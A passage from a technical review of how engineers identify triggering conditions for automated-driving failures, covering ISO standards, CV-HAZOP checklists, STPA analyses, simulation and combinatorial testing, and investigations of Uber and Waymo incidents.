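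With this order, teams do much of their guessing before they design tests. A team that lists "the training data may not represent older patients" as a risk has already made its guess, and can then use the technical specification to find a suitable kind of test. The specification also adds two stages to the usual sequence for software, one for testing the data and one for testing the model by itself.

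ISTQB's syllabus on AI testing is training material for an exam, so no one is required to follow it. Its advice on tolerances helps testers judge the result of testing a guess, but doesn't help them come up with the guess.

### Naming a technique without teaching it

Standards on AI testing have been criticized for naming techniques without explaining how to use them. Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, objected that a 2020 ISO/IEC report recommended combinatorial testing without saying what testers should do or whether it works for images. The objection applies more strongly to error guessing. Readers can look up a procedure for combinatorial testing elsewhere, but Myers didn't think error guessing had one.

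Neither the 2019 tables nor the requirement that Hawkins restates specifies how many people should guess, what they should know or when they may stop. Suppose two teams build the same radar-based emergency brake. One takes an afternoon to list three objects that might return a false echo, while the other interviews mechanics, test drivers and radar engineers for a month and lists sixty. Both can test everything on their lists and truthfully report that they used error guessing based on knowledge or experience.

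In the draft of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO explains that AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too quickly, for the document to give detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk, so each project has to build its own safety argument. This is a good reason not to set one haze limit for every camera, but a weaker reason for saying so little about error guessing, because a rule that teams must record who contributed to a list of guesses, and which sources they consulted, could apply to any technology, including both radar and neural networks.

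The criticism is also more justified about when to stop than about where to look. The categories in clause 7 of the 2019 text would have led even the hurried team to consider reflections and road infrastructure, and the 2022 edition has about thirty pages of further guidance on analysing scenarios and systems. An engineer who works through these starts from a much better position than Myers's readers did, but still can't tell from having covered every category whether the list under each one is long enough.

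Revisions now under way could address this. ISO lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. Work on the second edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, and had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026. A new edition of ISO 26262 is also in preparation, and its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, was in working draft in March. The most relevant project may be a technical report begun on 2 June 2026, which DIN lists as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Technical reports set no requirements, so carmakers would be free to ignore even a good chapter on error guessing.

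## Experts write catalogues of triggering conditions, from 2015

The standards leave each company to work out how its engineers should come up with guesses. Chemical engineers had long used a procedure for this, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They combine each property of a plant, such as the flow through a pipe, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". They then have to say what "more flow" would mean in that pipe and what could go wrong as a result.

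In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied the procedure to computer vision, the software that extracts information from pictures. They preferred it to two other common methods because it requires little prior knowledge of the system and its guide words help people come up with ideas.

### Guide words for a camera

The group began with a model that fits almost any vision system. In this model, light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or water, bounces off objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. Information can get lost at every stage, and the group defined a hazard as any circumstance that causes this. They divided the model into seven parts and described them with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium and the texture of an object.

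Seven of their 17 guide words are standard in any HAZOP, including "other than", which means that something else has replaced what the designers expected. The group added ten about space and time, such as "close" and "faster". Pairing each guide word with each parameter gives 884 combinations. At least three people covered each part of the model. They tried to find a meaning for every combination, worked out its consequences and any hazard that might follow, and then compared their results.

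The work took nine experts a year, according to a short account of the project by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. The experts produced a public list of 947 entries, which is more than the number of combinations because some combinations had several meanings, though others had none.

| Part of the system | Parameter and guide word | Meaning | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources | Number, more | There are more lamps than expected | Too few shadows for an algorithm that relies on them |
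| Single object | Texture, no | The surface is blank | The algorithm can't match points between two pictures |
| Several objects | Positions, spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses one with another |
| Several objects | Reflectance, close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes the mirrored scene for a real one |
| Camera electronics | Exposure, less | The exposure is too short | Dark areas lose their detail |

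The entry about shadows, from a published copy of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, shows how the guide words help. The same combination also produces the obvious entry, an overexposed picture. Someone asked only to worry about too much light would probably have stopped at overexposure.

### Holes in the test sets

Zendel and colleagues then used the list to examine pictures that other researchers already used to test stereo vision, in which a program estimates distances by matching points between the pictures from two cameras. Six experts went through the 947 entries. They judged 552 irrelevant to stereo vision and could not decide about 106 from the pictures alone. They then looked for an example of each of the remaining 289 in three popular test sets.

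| Test set | Pairs of pictures | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

At least 122 of the 289 hazards were missing from all three sets, and more if any hazard appeared in more than one set. The missing hazards included many effects of interacting light sources, of the medium and of the camera's sensor. More pictures helped only a little, since KITTI has eight times as many as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards.

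These percentages give error guessing a kind of coverage measure. The total comes from a public list, so a tester can't reach 100 per cent by writing a short list of their own. The measure still leaves out any hazard the nine experts missed.

The group also checked whether the hazards caused errors. They marked the affected areas in the pictures and ran six stereo programs, counting a pixel as wrong if its match was off by more than two pixels. In all 18 comparisons, the error rate in the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate in the whole pictures. Boxes of the same size placed at random had about the same error rate as the whole pictures, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference.

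The results for KITTI were erratic because its correct distances come from a laser scanner, and reflections and very dark materials disturb the scanner as well as the cameras. Only 37 per cent of the pixels in the marked areas had a correct distance to compare with, against 46 per cent overall. A triggering condition can therefore impair the test oracle as well as the system being tested.

This experiment supports the entries on the checklist but gives little evidence about what the checklist lacks, because the group did not investigate errors outside the marked areas. The six programs also followed hand-written rules for matching pixels, so the results may not carry over to learned models. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), Zendel and colleagues repeated the experiment with an improved checklist, five test sets and nine programs. The pictures with hazards again tended to be the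 difficult ones. By Zendel's 2023 dissertation, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, the checklist had grown to more than 1,000 entries.

### Working back from a dangerous command

A vision checklist can't cover a whole car, which also has to choose actions and may have to hand control back to a person. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published an example list for such a system in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020). The report covers a generic "highway chauffeur", which steers by itself on the highway but needs a driver who can take over when prompted.

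The experts began with the known limits of the sensors and algorithms, which is the more familiar way of guessing. For example, an engineer who knows that radar has trouble with narrow objects will soon guess that it could miss a motorcycle.

Then they used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the commands that a controller can give and asks when giving each one, or failing to give it, would be dangerous. The controllers were the computer and the driver. The computer could move the car sideways within its lane, change lanes or ask the driver to take over.

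For a lane change, the analysts considered four states of the target lane (clear, or with a vehicle alongside, slightly ahead or slightly behind) and two states of the current lane (clear, or with something ahead). They applied six guide words to each of the eight resulting situations, which produced 48 questions about a single command. One answer was that the car might start changing lanes too late when something is ahead of it. The causes they identified included a film of water on the radar antenna, poor visibility for the camera and an algorithm that is slow to detect free space in the next lane.

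The two approaches together gave 81 potential triggering events.

| Source of the problem | Triggering events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 10 | It can't see black ice |
| Radar | 6 | It misses a motorcycle or bicycle because of its thin profile |
| Satellite positioning and maps | 4 | The map is out of date |
| Algorithms | 35 | One takes skid marks for lane lines |
| System as a whole | 4 | Worn tyres change how the car responds |
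| Driver and controls | 22 | A passenger switches the screen to a media player, and the driver can't reach the controls |

The case of the passenger with the media player shows why it helps to treat the driver as a controller. Nothing is wrong with the screen and the passenger has done nothing unusual. A list that began with the limits of the radar would not have included this case.

Becker and colleagues also drew up 210 variables to help people think of scenarios, partly from the categories that NHTSA uses to record fatal crashes. The variables led them to consider that a car may follow the vehicle ahead when lane markings are missing, and that vehicle may be swerving.

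They ran no simulations or road tests, so all 81 entries are still unconfirmed. They also warn that the list is illustrative and incomplete, even for this generic system.

### How specific an entry should be

Many of the entries are hard to test as written. One is that the algorithm that locates the car in its lane may get the position wrong. In the terms of the 2022 standard, this is a wrong output, and it doesn't identify a condition that a tester could set up. Another is that the camera may work less well in weather or lighting that reduces visibility, which is true of any camera.

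Becker and colleagues point out that ISO's 2019 document gave no clear guidance on how detailed an entry should be. Its examples ranged from "special road conditions" to a heavy woollen coat. A team can write a short list of general entries and leave the details until later, or try to choose detailed ones from "nearly infinite possibilities". One expert the researchers interviewed worked for an organisation that did both.

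Their own solution was to refine general entries with the 210 variables. "The camera may miss lane markings with low contrast" becomes a set of entries about raised reflective studs, markings just after the road changes from asphalt to concrete, and short markings at roadworks. A tester can find or build all of these. An appendix also separates variables that could set off a failure from those that only make it worse. For example, snow on the road could stop a camera from seeing the lane lines, whereas a bend would only make that failure worse.

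Classifications like this one help people notice empty categories. Another common classification has six layers: the road and its signs, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the weather and light, and digital information such as messages between cars. A team with forty entries about weather and none about roadworks can see that it should look at roadworks next. But a category can look complete when it isn't. One of the 210 variables, "Animal in Road", includes the moose but doesn't prompt anyone to think of it.

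### Choosing a test for each entry

*SOTIF strategy for the validation of a GNSS based vehicle localization sensor*, a white paper from the German supplier Bosch, describes how a company can use such a list. The sensor locates a car to within about ten centimetres, using satellites, motion sensors and wheel speed. The dangerous failure is an error larger than a set limit, such as three metres, without a timely warning. Bosch's target is no more than one such failure in 100,000 hours.

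The engineers keep revising a "validation catalogue" of suspected triggering conditions. They trace the signal from satellite to car and list what could disturb it on the way. They also use the customer's requirements, the operational design domain, the design of the sensor, their own experience and past incidents with other navigation systems. The entries include storms in the upper atmosphere that delay the signals, and unannounced changes in satellite orbits.

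Next, the engineers estimate how often each condition occurs. Conditions that occur at least once per hundred hours of driving count as "nominal". Test drives can cover these, because the engineers evaluate more than 1,000 hours of representative driving and should meet each one about ten times. Rarer conditions count as "exceptional" and usually need a simulation or an analysis, though some rare conditions that are already known, such as aquaplaning, still get their own test drives.

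The simulations repeat a difficult drive many times with random flaws in the satellite signals, the correction data and the motion sensors. The engineers choose enough runs to make the worst combination of flaws likely to turn up. The simulations can therefore find combinations that nobody has listed in a catalogue, but only among the kinds of flaw that someone has put into the simulation.

For exceptional conditions, Bosch also uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the events that could cause it and gives each a probability. Suppose a storm that would cause a dangerous error occurs once in 10,000 hours, and the sensor's own checks catch 95 per cent of such errors. One error then goes undetected every 200,000 hours, which is within the target. If the storms are ten times as frequent, one error goes undetected every 20,000 hours, and the sensor misses the target.

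This is a guess about frequency, like ISO's assumption about drinks cans, but Bosch's engineers record how much they trust each guess. They say a reliable estimate is almost impossible for disturbances in the upper atmosphere, so that entry could get a low confidence rating. They then prioritize entries with low confidence and a large effect on the result, and test them by feeding simulated disturbances into the system.

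### Showing that a condition matters

A car that crashes in fog might have crashed on a clear day too, so the crash alone does not prove that fog caused it. Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, describe how to test whether a suspected condition is responsible, using simulation software from AVL, an Austrian engineering company. The tester runs the same scenarios with and without the condition and compares the results. If the condition makes the system perform unacceptably, it counts as an actual triggering condition, not just a potential one. The comparison also gives the threshold at which the condition begins to matter.

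The software first turns words into numbers. Heavy snow becomes a visibility of at most 500 metres, a light level between 1 and 2,000 lux and a factor of 0.8 on the road's friction. Night means less than 1 lux. If the tester selects both, the software uses the stricter limit for each quantity, so heavy snow at night has a light level below 1 lux and a friction factor of 0.8.

The moose from the earlier example shows why testers should run these conditions both separately and together. At 80 km/h, the car needs about 41 metres to stop on a dry road, or about 51 if snow cuts its braking by a fifth. Suppose the detector finds the moose at 60 metres in daylight and 45 metres at night. The car can then stop in time on snow in daylight or on a dry road at night, but not on snow at night.

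| | Dry road (41 m to stop) | Snowy road (51 m to stop) |
|---|---|---|
| Day (detection at 60 m) | Stops | Stops |
| Night (detection at 45 m) | Stops | Hits the moose |

A tester who tried only snow by day and a dry road at night would rule out both snow and darkness. The run with snow at night reveals the crash, and the other three show that the crash requires both conditions. But by Czarnecki and Kuwajima's rule, only the darkness counts as a triggering condition, because friction doesn't change the image.

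This kind of confirmation depends on how well the numbers represent the triggering condition. Those three quantities don't include snow stuck to the lens, for example, so a car that passes the simulated snowstorm may still fail in a real one. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues explain the method but don't report results for a particular car.

### Letting a computer combine the entries

Experts can list conditions such as snow, night and two pedestrians, but they can't write out every combination. Franz Wotawa's group at Graz University of Technology (TU Graz) and AVL had a computer combine them. The experts write an ontology, a formal description of the things in a scenario, their attributes and how they relate to each other. An ontology can draw on various kinds of knowledge, such as the rules of the road, which Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues (2024) use in *Ontology-based Scenario Generation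 for Automated Driving Systems Verification and Validation*.

*Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions* (Li, Tao and Wotawa, 2020) describes the Graz method. A program converts the ontology into a list of variables with their possible values, plus rules that exclude impossible cases, such as two pedestrians in the same spot. A second program picks combinations of values. The computer then turns the combinations into exact scenarios and runs them in a simulator to check whether the car hits anything.

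Trying every combination would take far too long, so the second program uses combinatorial testing, which relies on the observation that most failures depend on only a few variables at once. In an example from Wotawa's slides, *Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions* (2022), a program has to run on computers that differ in five components, with 72 possible configurations. Each test covers ten pairs of components, so ten tests are enough to include every pair.

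TU Graz reported that nine of 319 generated cases (just under 3 per cent) ended in accidents. In one accident, two people approached from different directions at the same time. The braking assistant did not detect both of them, and its braking manoeuvre led to one of them being badly hit. An expert might have listed a pedestrian from the left and a pedestrian from the right as separate tests, and the car might have passed both.

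A later experiment shows that covering combinations of more variables can take many more tests. In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) tested two prototypes of an emergency brake. Their ontology came from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. Covering every pair of values took 978 tests, and covering every group of three took 21,418.

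| | Tests | Crashes, first prototype | Crashes, second prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (average of ten runs) | 978 | 39 | 34 |
| Every pair | 978 | 36 | 77 |
| Every group of three | 21,418 | 1,851 | 1,898 |

On the first prototype, covering every pair found no more crashes than choosing at random, and it missed one of the five types of crash, a collision with the vehicle in front. The larger set found two such collisions in its 21,418 tests, and one of the ten random runs also found one. Covering every pair did better on the second prototype, where it produced all five types and none of the random runs did.

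The computer can only combine what the experts have put in. Klück and colleagues' ontology contains one to three vehicles and up to two pedestrians, with their speeds and positions. It has no weather and no animals, so even a complete set of combinations would not include a moose in fog. Leaving out weather can hide failures, as in a generated case from Wotawa's slides where the car avoids a crash on a dry road but not on a wet one.

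It is also hard to tell whether an ontology is complete enough. In *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing*, Zipfl and colleagues (2023) say the right level of detail depends on the system under test, and propose a measure of coverage by category. *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) still describes ontology coverage as a problem that existing work had not addressed.

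### How far to trust the experts

Experts can write these lists before a working system exists, which is a practical advantage over any method that needs one. Becker and colleagues produced 81 suspicions about a car that nobody had built, when the design would still have been easy to change. The lists can also improve tests that people already trust. Researchers had been ranking stereo programs on the Middlebury and KITTI pictures for years before Zendel and colleagues counted what was missing from the pictures.

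A team can refine vague entries without any new idea, though it takes time, as Becker and colleagues did with the lane markings. Vagueness is therefore a weaker objection to catalogues than it seems. Bosch's rule that every entry must have a suitable form of test also helps, since an engineer who tries to choose one for "bad weather" will soon notice that the entry is too vague.

The number of combinations is a more serious problem. The 289 hazards relevant to stereo vision form 41,616 pairs and almost four million groups of three. One test can cover many of these at once, so far fewer tests are needed, but each hazard also comes in degrees, which adds more cases. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues concede that people can't cover the real world's triggering conditions by hand, and the specialists whom Becker and colleagues interviewed doubted that anyone would ever identify all the unknown hazardous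 scenarios.

Shared blind spots are the hardest problem, because neither more detail nor more combinations will reveal them. When several people work through the same guide words, they catch what one of them overlooks but not what they all take for granted. Nine computer vision experts wrote the vision checklist, and they defined a hazard as a loss of information. But the detector can miss the cow on asphalt in a sharp, well-lit picture, where no information is lost. The guide word "where else" could have led someone to the cow, but only if they already suspected that the background mattered. A tenth computer vision expert would probably have added less than someone who had spent that year looking at the mistakes of trained models.

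## Accidents and recorded drives correct the lists, from 2018

Once automated cars were on public roads, engineers could check their guesses against what went wrong. The cars record what their software detects, predicts and decides, often to a tenth of a second. In four well-documented cases from 2018 to 2026, people had already thought of the condition in which the car failed but had not foreseen how the software would respond to it.

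### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected her.

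| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
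| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, it discarded those positions, so it never detected that the woman was moving across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian. Even the correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intended to cross. It would still have had to predict her path from her movement, which required her classification to stay the same.

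Because of the delay, the car no longer had room to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. When the software first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, she was about 50 metres away, and the car could have stopped in about 42. By the time the software detected the danger, she was about 22 metres away, and stopping would have taken at least 27. The software then delayed braking for another second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm. The operator, who was supposed to take over, was looking down at her phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

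The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. It exposed a performance insufficiency, because the software could not settle on a classification. It also exposed insufficiencies of specification, because the design did not account for jaywalkers and discarded an object's history whenever its classification changed.

Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and some had met them during tests. But the company relied on the operator to deal with them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and a test with a jaywalking dummy might not have revealed the problem either. If the software had consistently classified the dummy as a pedestrian, it could have predicted the dummy's path and stopped, so the tester would probably have had to add the bicycle.

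Volvo built the car with an emergency brake that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but the brake was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. In the simulations, the brake prevented the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes.

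### Waymo and the stopped school bus

In the United States, drivers must stop and wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. This condition was already familiar in 2018. Uber's vehicle operators could log unusual events on a tablet that year, and the NTSB's example of such an event is a stopped school bus.

In September 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, began stopping or slowing for school buses and then driving on too soon. Waymo explained the cause in a filing with the safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The taxis' software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes treated a taxi waiting for a school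 bus as blocking the bus, and moved the taxi out of the way.

The triggering condition was a stopped school bus that the car seemed to be obstructing. The failure was an insufficiency of specification, because the software could prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped. Waymo had foreseen school buses and written rules for them, but its engineers identified the conflict only in October, after illegal passes had increased.

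Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that they would remain stopped for school buses. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. But the problem continued. The NTSB is investigating an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, along with similar incidents there. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, as Claims Journal reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

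The repair may still have had some effect. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, the period afterwards was much longer, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March. But either the conflict between the two rules was not the whole explanation, or the update did not fully resolve it.

### Roadworks and floodwater in 2026

Two more Waymo recalls followed in 2026. In April, six of its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for these later events: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or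 it prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard.

Roadworks had been on published lists for years. Becker and colleagues' 2020 list included short lane markings at roadworks, but that entry would not lead a tester to build a scene in which the car drives between two cones to get away from something else. The cars in Phoenix and California could fail at roadworks for different reasons, so fixing one failure would not necessarily prevent the other.

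On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 64 km/h speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The triggering condition was deep water on a fairly fast road. Somebody had foreseen the water, since the software could detect it. The insufficiency was in the response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes software that might slow for such water without stopping. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places where flooding was more likely.

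### Suspicions checked against thousands of accidents

An investigation usually explains one crash or one kind of crash. VVM, a German research project led by Bosch and BMW from 2019 to 2023, worked on a broader method for city driving. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers look for "criticality phenomena". These are factors, such as a parked van that hides a pedestrian, that are associated with a higher risk to the people in a traffic situation.

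Experts suggest a phenomenon, or researchers notice one in data. The researchers define it precisely enough for a computer to search for it and check whether it is associated with higher risk. If it is, they draw a diagram of how it might cause the danger and test the diagram, for instance in a simulation. If it isn't, they refine the phenomenon or drop it. In *Application of SET Level results in the VVMethods Project*, Galbas, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) say that the team repeats this process until it has explained all the phenomena in its data. This assumes that the number of relevant phenomena is manageable and that each one will leave traces as the data grow.

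Babisch and colleagues, whose results Neurohr and colleagues summarise, tried out the early steps on GIDAS, a German database of 38,571 reconstructed accidents. They began with 166 phenomena that experts suspected and selected 15,417 urban accidents involving a passenger car. They then queried the database for each phenomenon and found 116 of the 166. The other 50 could still be harmful, since the database contains only what investigators recorded.

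Only 94 accidents contained none of the phenomena, and a typical accident contained five or six. These figures may overstate how complete the experts' list is, because some of the phenomena are so broad that few accidents would have none of them. In 55 per cent of the accidents, for example, two road users intended to cross the same spot. The 94 exceptions are probably the best place to start extending the list.

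The researchers also estimated the risk associated with each phenomenon by multiplying the overall accident rate by the share of accidents in which the phenomenon occurred, then by the probability that such an accident was of a given severity. For example, accidents with an occlusion, where something blocks the view, injured people 189 times per billion kilometres. About 17.2 per cent of these caused serious injury or death, or roughly 33 per billion kilometres.

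| Phenomenon | Share of accidents | All injury accidents per billion km | Serious or fatal | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended paths cross | 55.1% | 455 | 70.3 | 1.4 |
| Occlusion | 22.9% | 189 | 32.6 | 0.4 |
| Another road user violates right of way | 20.3% | 168 | 30.2 | 0.9 |

A team can use these figures to decide which guesses to test first, depending on what it wants to prevent. Occlusion is associated with a slightly higher number of serious accidents than right-of-way violations are, but with fewer than half as many fatal ones. A team can also use the data to find combinations that are worse than their parts. When occlusion and a right-of-way violation occurred together, 20.9 per cent of accidents caused serious injury or death, a higher share than for either phenomenon overall.

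Human drivers' accidents can be a good guide to those of automated cars. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, according to NHTSA. Waymo reported minor injuries. Occlusion was already on the VVM list because human drivers have this kind of accident too.

But no human driver would lose track of a pedestrian because they couldn't decide whether she was a bicycle. The GIDAS study covered only phenomena that matter in human traffic. Neurohr and colleagues put errors that come from real sensors and software in a separate group. They say engineers can identify these errors only for a specific system, by generalising from what they observe it do. Identifying them therefore requires records from automated cars.

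### Rebuilding the moments when a driver took over

Test drives produce few crashes but many disengagements, in which the safety driver takes control or the automated system switches off. Volkswagen recorded disengagements in a fleet of prototypes in Hamburg in 2019. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a thesis at the Technical University of Dortmund, describes a program that turns these disengagements into scenarios for a simulator. Zhu wanted to offset the biases of experts, whose workshops had produced 122 suspected conditions from ten driving scenarios.

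In one case, a car was turning left at a green light while a cyclist rode over the crosswalk ahead. The software detected the cyclist but did not slow the car, so the driver took over. Only three of the 163 objects in the software's record of the scene mattered: the cyclist, another cyclist coming from the right and a vehicle following behind. Many of the others were far away, and some had impossible sizes or did not exist.

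Zhu's program first gives each object one fixed size and class. It works out the size from when the car had the best view, for example when another vehicle was close alongside with nothing in between. It then keeps the objects that could affect the car's manoeuvre, based on their lane, the traffic rules and whether they were within braking distance. It always keeps the vehicle directly behind, because sudden braking could cause a rear collision. Finally, it deletes phantom objects, such as those that appear too briefly or seem to crash into several others, and repairs interrupted tracks.

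Zhu extracted the five seconds before and after each of the 146 disengagements. In a check on ten of these clips, the program reduced the number of objects from 1,154 to 71. It kept all 50 that people had labelled as relevant, and deleted all 22 phantoms without removing a real object by mistake. The repair of interrupted tracks was tested much less, since it came up only once in the ten clips.

Engineers can then run the cleaned-up scene with the same driving software. If the car fails again, the arrangement of road users is probably to blame, and the engineers should look at how the software plans its actions. If it doesn't, they should look at what the program removed or corrected. In Tempe, for example, the program would have replaced the changing classes that caused the failure with a single class for the woman. The failure might then have disappeared, which would have pointed the engineers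 towards the software's perception.

Zhu could not carry out this step because the software from the Hamburg drives was no longer available. The program therefore produced scenes for engineers to examine but had not yet confirmed any triggering conditions. It also cannot restore an object that the car never detected. If a safety driver brakes for a moose that the software missed completely, the reconstructed scene will show an empty road. Some disengagements also have causes other than a functional insufficiency, such as a software crash or a driver taking over unnecessarily.

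### Looking for scenes that do not fit

A test fleet records far more scenes than experts can watch, so Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, used a computer to pick out the scenes that the experts' existing list explained poorly. The researchers, from Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern, used a car with four lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. A neural network searched the lidar data for other vehicles, and the failure they studied was a missed vehicle.

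Two experts began by setting out what they thought caused such misses, in the form of a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each variable has arrows pointing to the variables it influences. Each variable also has a table of probabilities, which depend only on the variables that point to it, known as its parents. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of a whole scene:

Pr(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Pr(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × Pr(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

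The experts' network had seven variables. In the network, weather influenced the state of the road and the lighting, which both influenced reflections. Reflections, occlusion and truncation (part of the vehicle lying outside the sensor's view) influenced whether a vehicle was missed.

The researchers filled in the tables by counting cases in a random 80 per cent of the data. For example, if the system missed 60 of 200 largely hidden vehicles with no reflection or truncation, the table would give a 0.3 probability of a miss in those circumstances.

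They used the other 20 per cent of the data to look for surprises. For each vehicle, the computer looked up the probability that the network gave to what had really happened. It then calculated a p-value, which measures how rare such a low probability was among the vehicles used to fill in the tables. Since many vehicles share the same probability, the p-value is a range:

from L / (M + 1) to (L + E + 1) / (M + 1)

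Here M is the number of vehicles used to fill in the tables, L is how many of them had a lower probability, and E is how many had the same probability. If M is 999, L is 20 and E is 59, the range runs from 0.02 to 0.08. The researchers set the threshold at 0.05, as earlier work had done. Half of this range lies below the threshold, so the vehicle gets a score of 0.5. It would get 1 if the whole range were below the threshold and 0 if it were all above.

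The computer flags a scene if its total score is more than 5 per cent of the number of vehicles in it. With ten vehicles the limit is 0.5, so two vehicles like the one above, with a total of 1, are enough. A successful detection can also be a surprise, if the network predicted that the lidar system would miss the vehicle.

The test flagged 3.68 per cent of the scenes on average. The experts examined the flagged scenes from the random split that produced the most. For missed vehicles, there were 62 flagged scenes, and the experts could name at least one possible new triggering condition in 33 of them. They accepted the other 29 as chance, though Adee and colleagues point out that those scenes could still contain a condition the experts didn't notice.

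Heavy traffic and vehicle dimensions came up most often, in 20 scenes each. A more specific suggestion, cars loaded on a trailer, came up in five. In eight scenes, the experts found errors in the labels for the vehicles' true positions, so the lidar system may have been right and the test oracle wrong.

The researchers then changed the network to include a suggestion, filled in the tables again and repeated the test. If fewer scenes were surprising, the suggestion helped explain the data. They also tried removing truncation, in case the experts had been wrong to include it.

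| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density influences missed vehicles | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density influences occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density influences reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Highway or city influences missed vehicles | −4.2% | Undecided |
| Whether the vehicle is parked, stopped or moving influences missed vehicles | +29.0% | Rejected |
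| Truncation no longer influences missed vehicles | +0.5% | Undecided |

The experts added traffic density to the network as an influence on both occlusion and missed vehicles. Vehicles in dense traffic often hide one another, but the result suggests that the lidar system also misses more of them for other reasons. A tester who puts one half-hidden car on an empty road could therefore underestimate how often the system misses vehicles in dense traffic.

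The experts could not decide about city driving because the data had only 863 points from cities, compared with 199,645 from highways. (Elsewhere the paper puts the whole data set at about 20,000 instances, so its true size is unclear.)

Traffic density is not a very surprising finding, and the more unusual suggestions went untested. For instance, the researchers could not add trailers to the network because nobody had labelled which vehicles were on trailers. They would first have to pay people to label the data or find a way to automate the labelling.

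A drop in flagged scenes also shows only that the network predicts the lidar system's performance better. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third variable could explain the apparent effect of traffic. To confirm that traffic density itself causes misses, a tester would need to compare the same scene with and without the extra vehicles, as Expósito Jiménez and colleagues do in simulation.

The random split is another weakness, because it puts similar scenes in both parts of the data, and the method works best if the rare scenes are absent from the part used to fill in the tables. If cars on trailers are common enough in both parts, the tables will already reflect the misses they cause, and those misses will look less surprising.

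### Failures that leave no record

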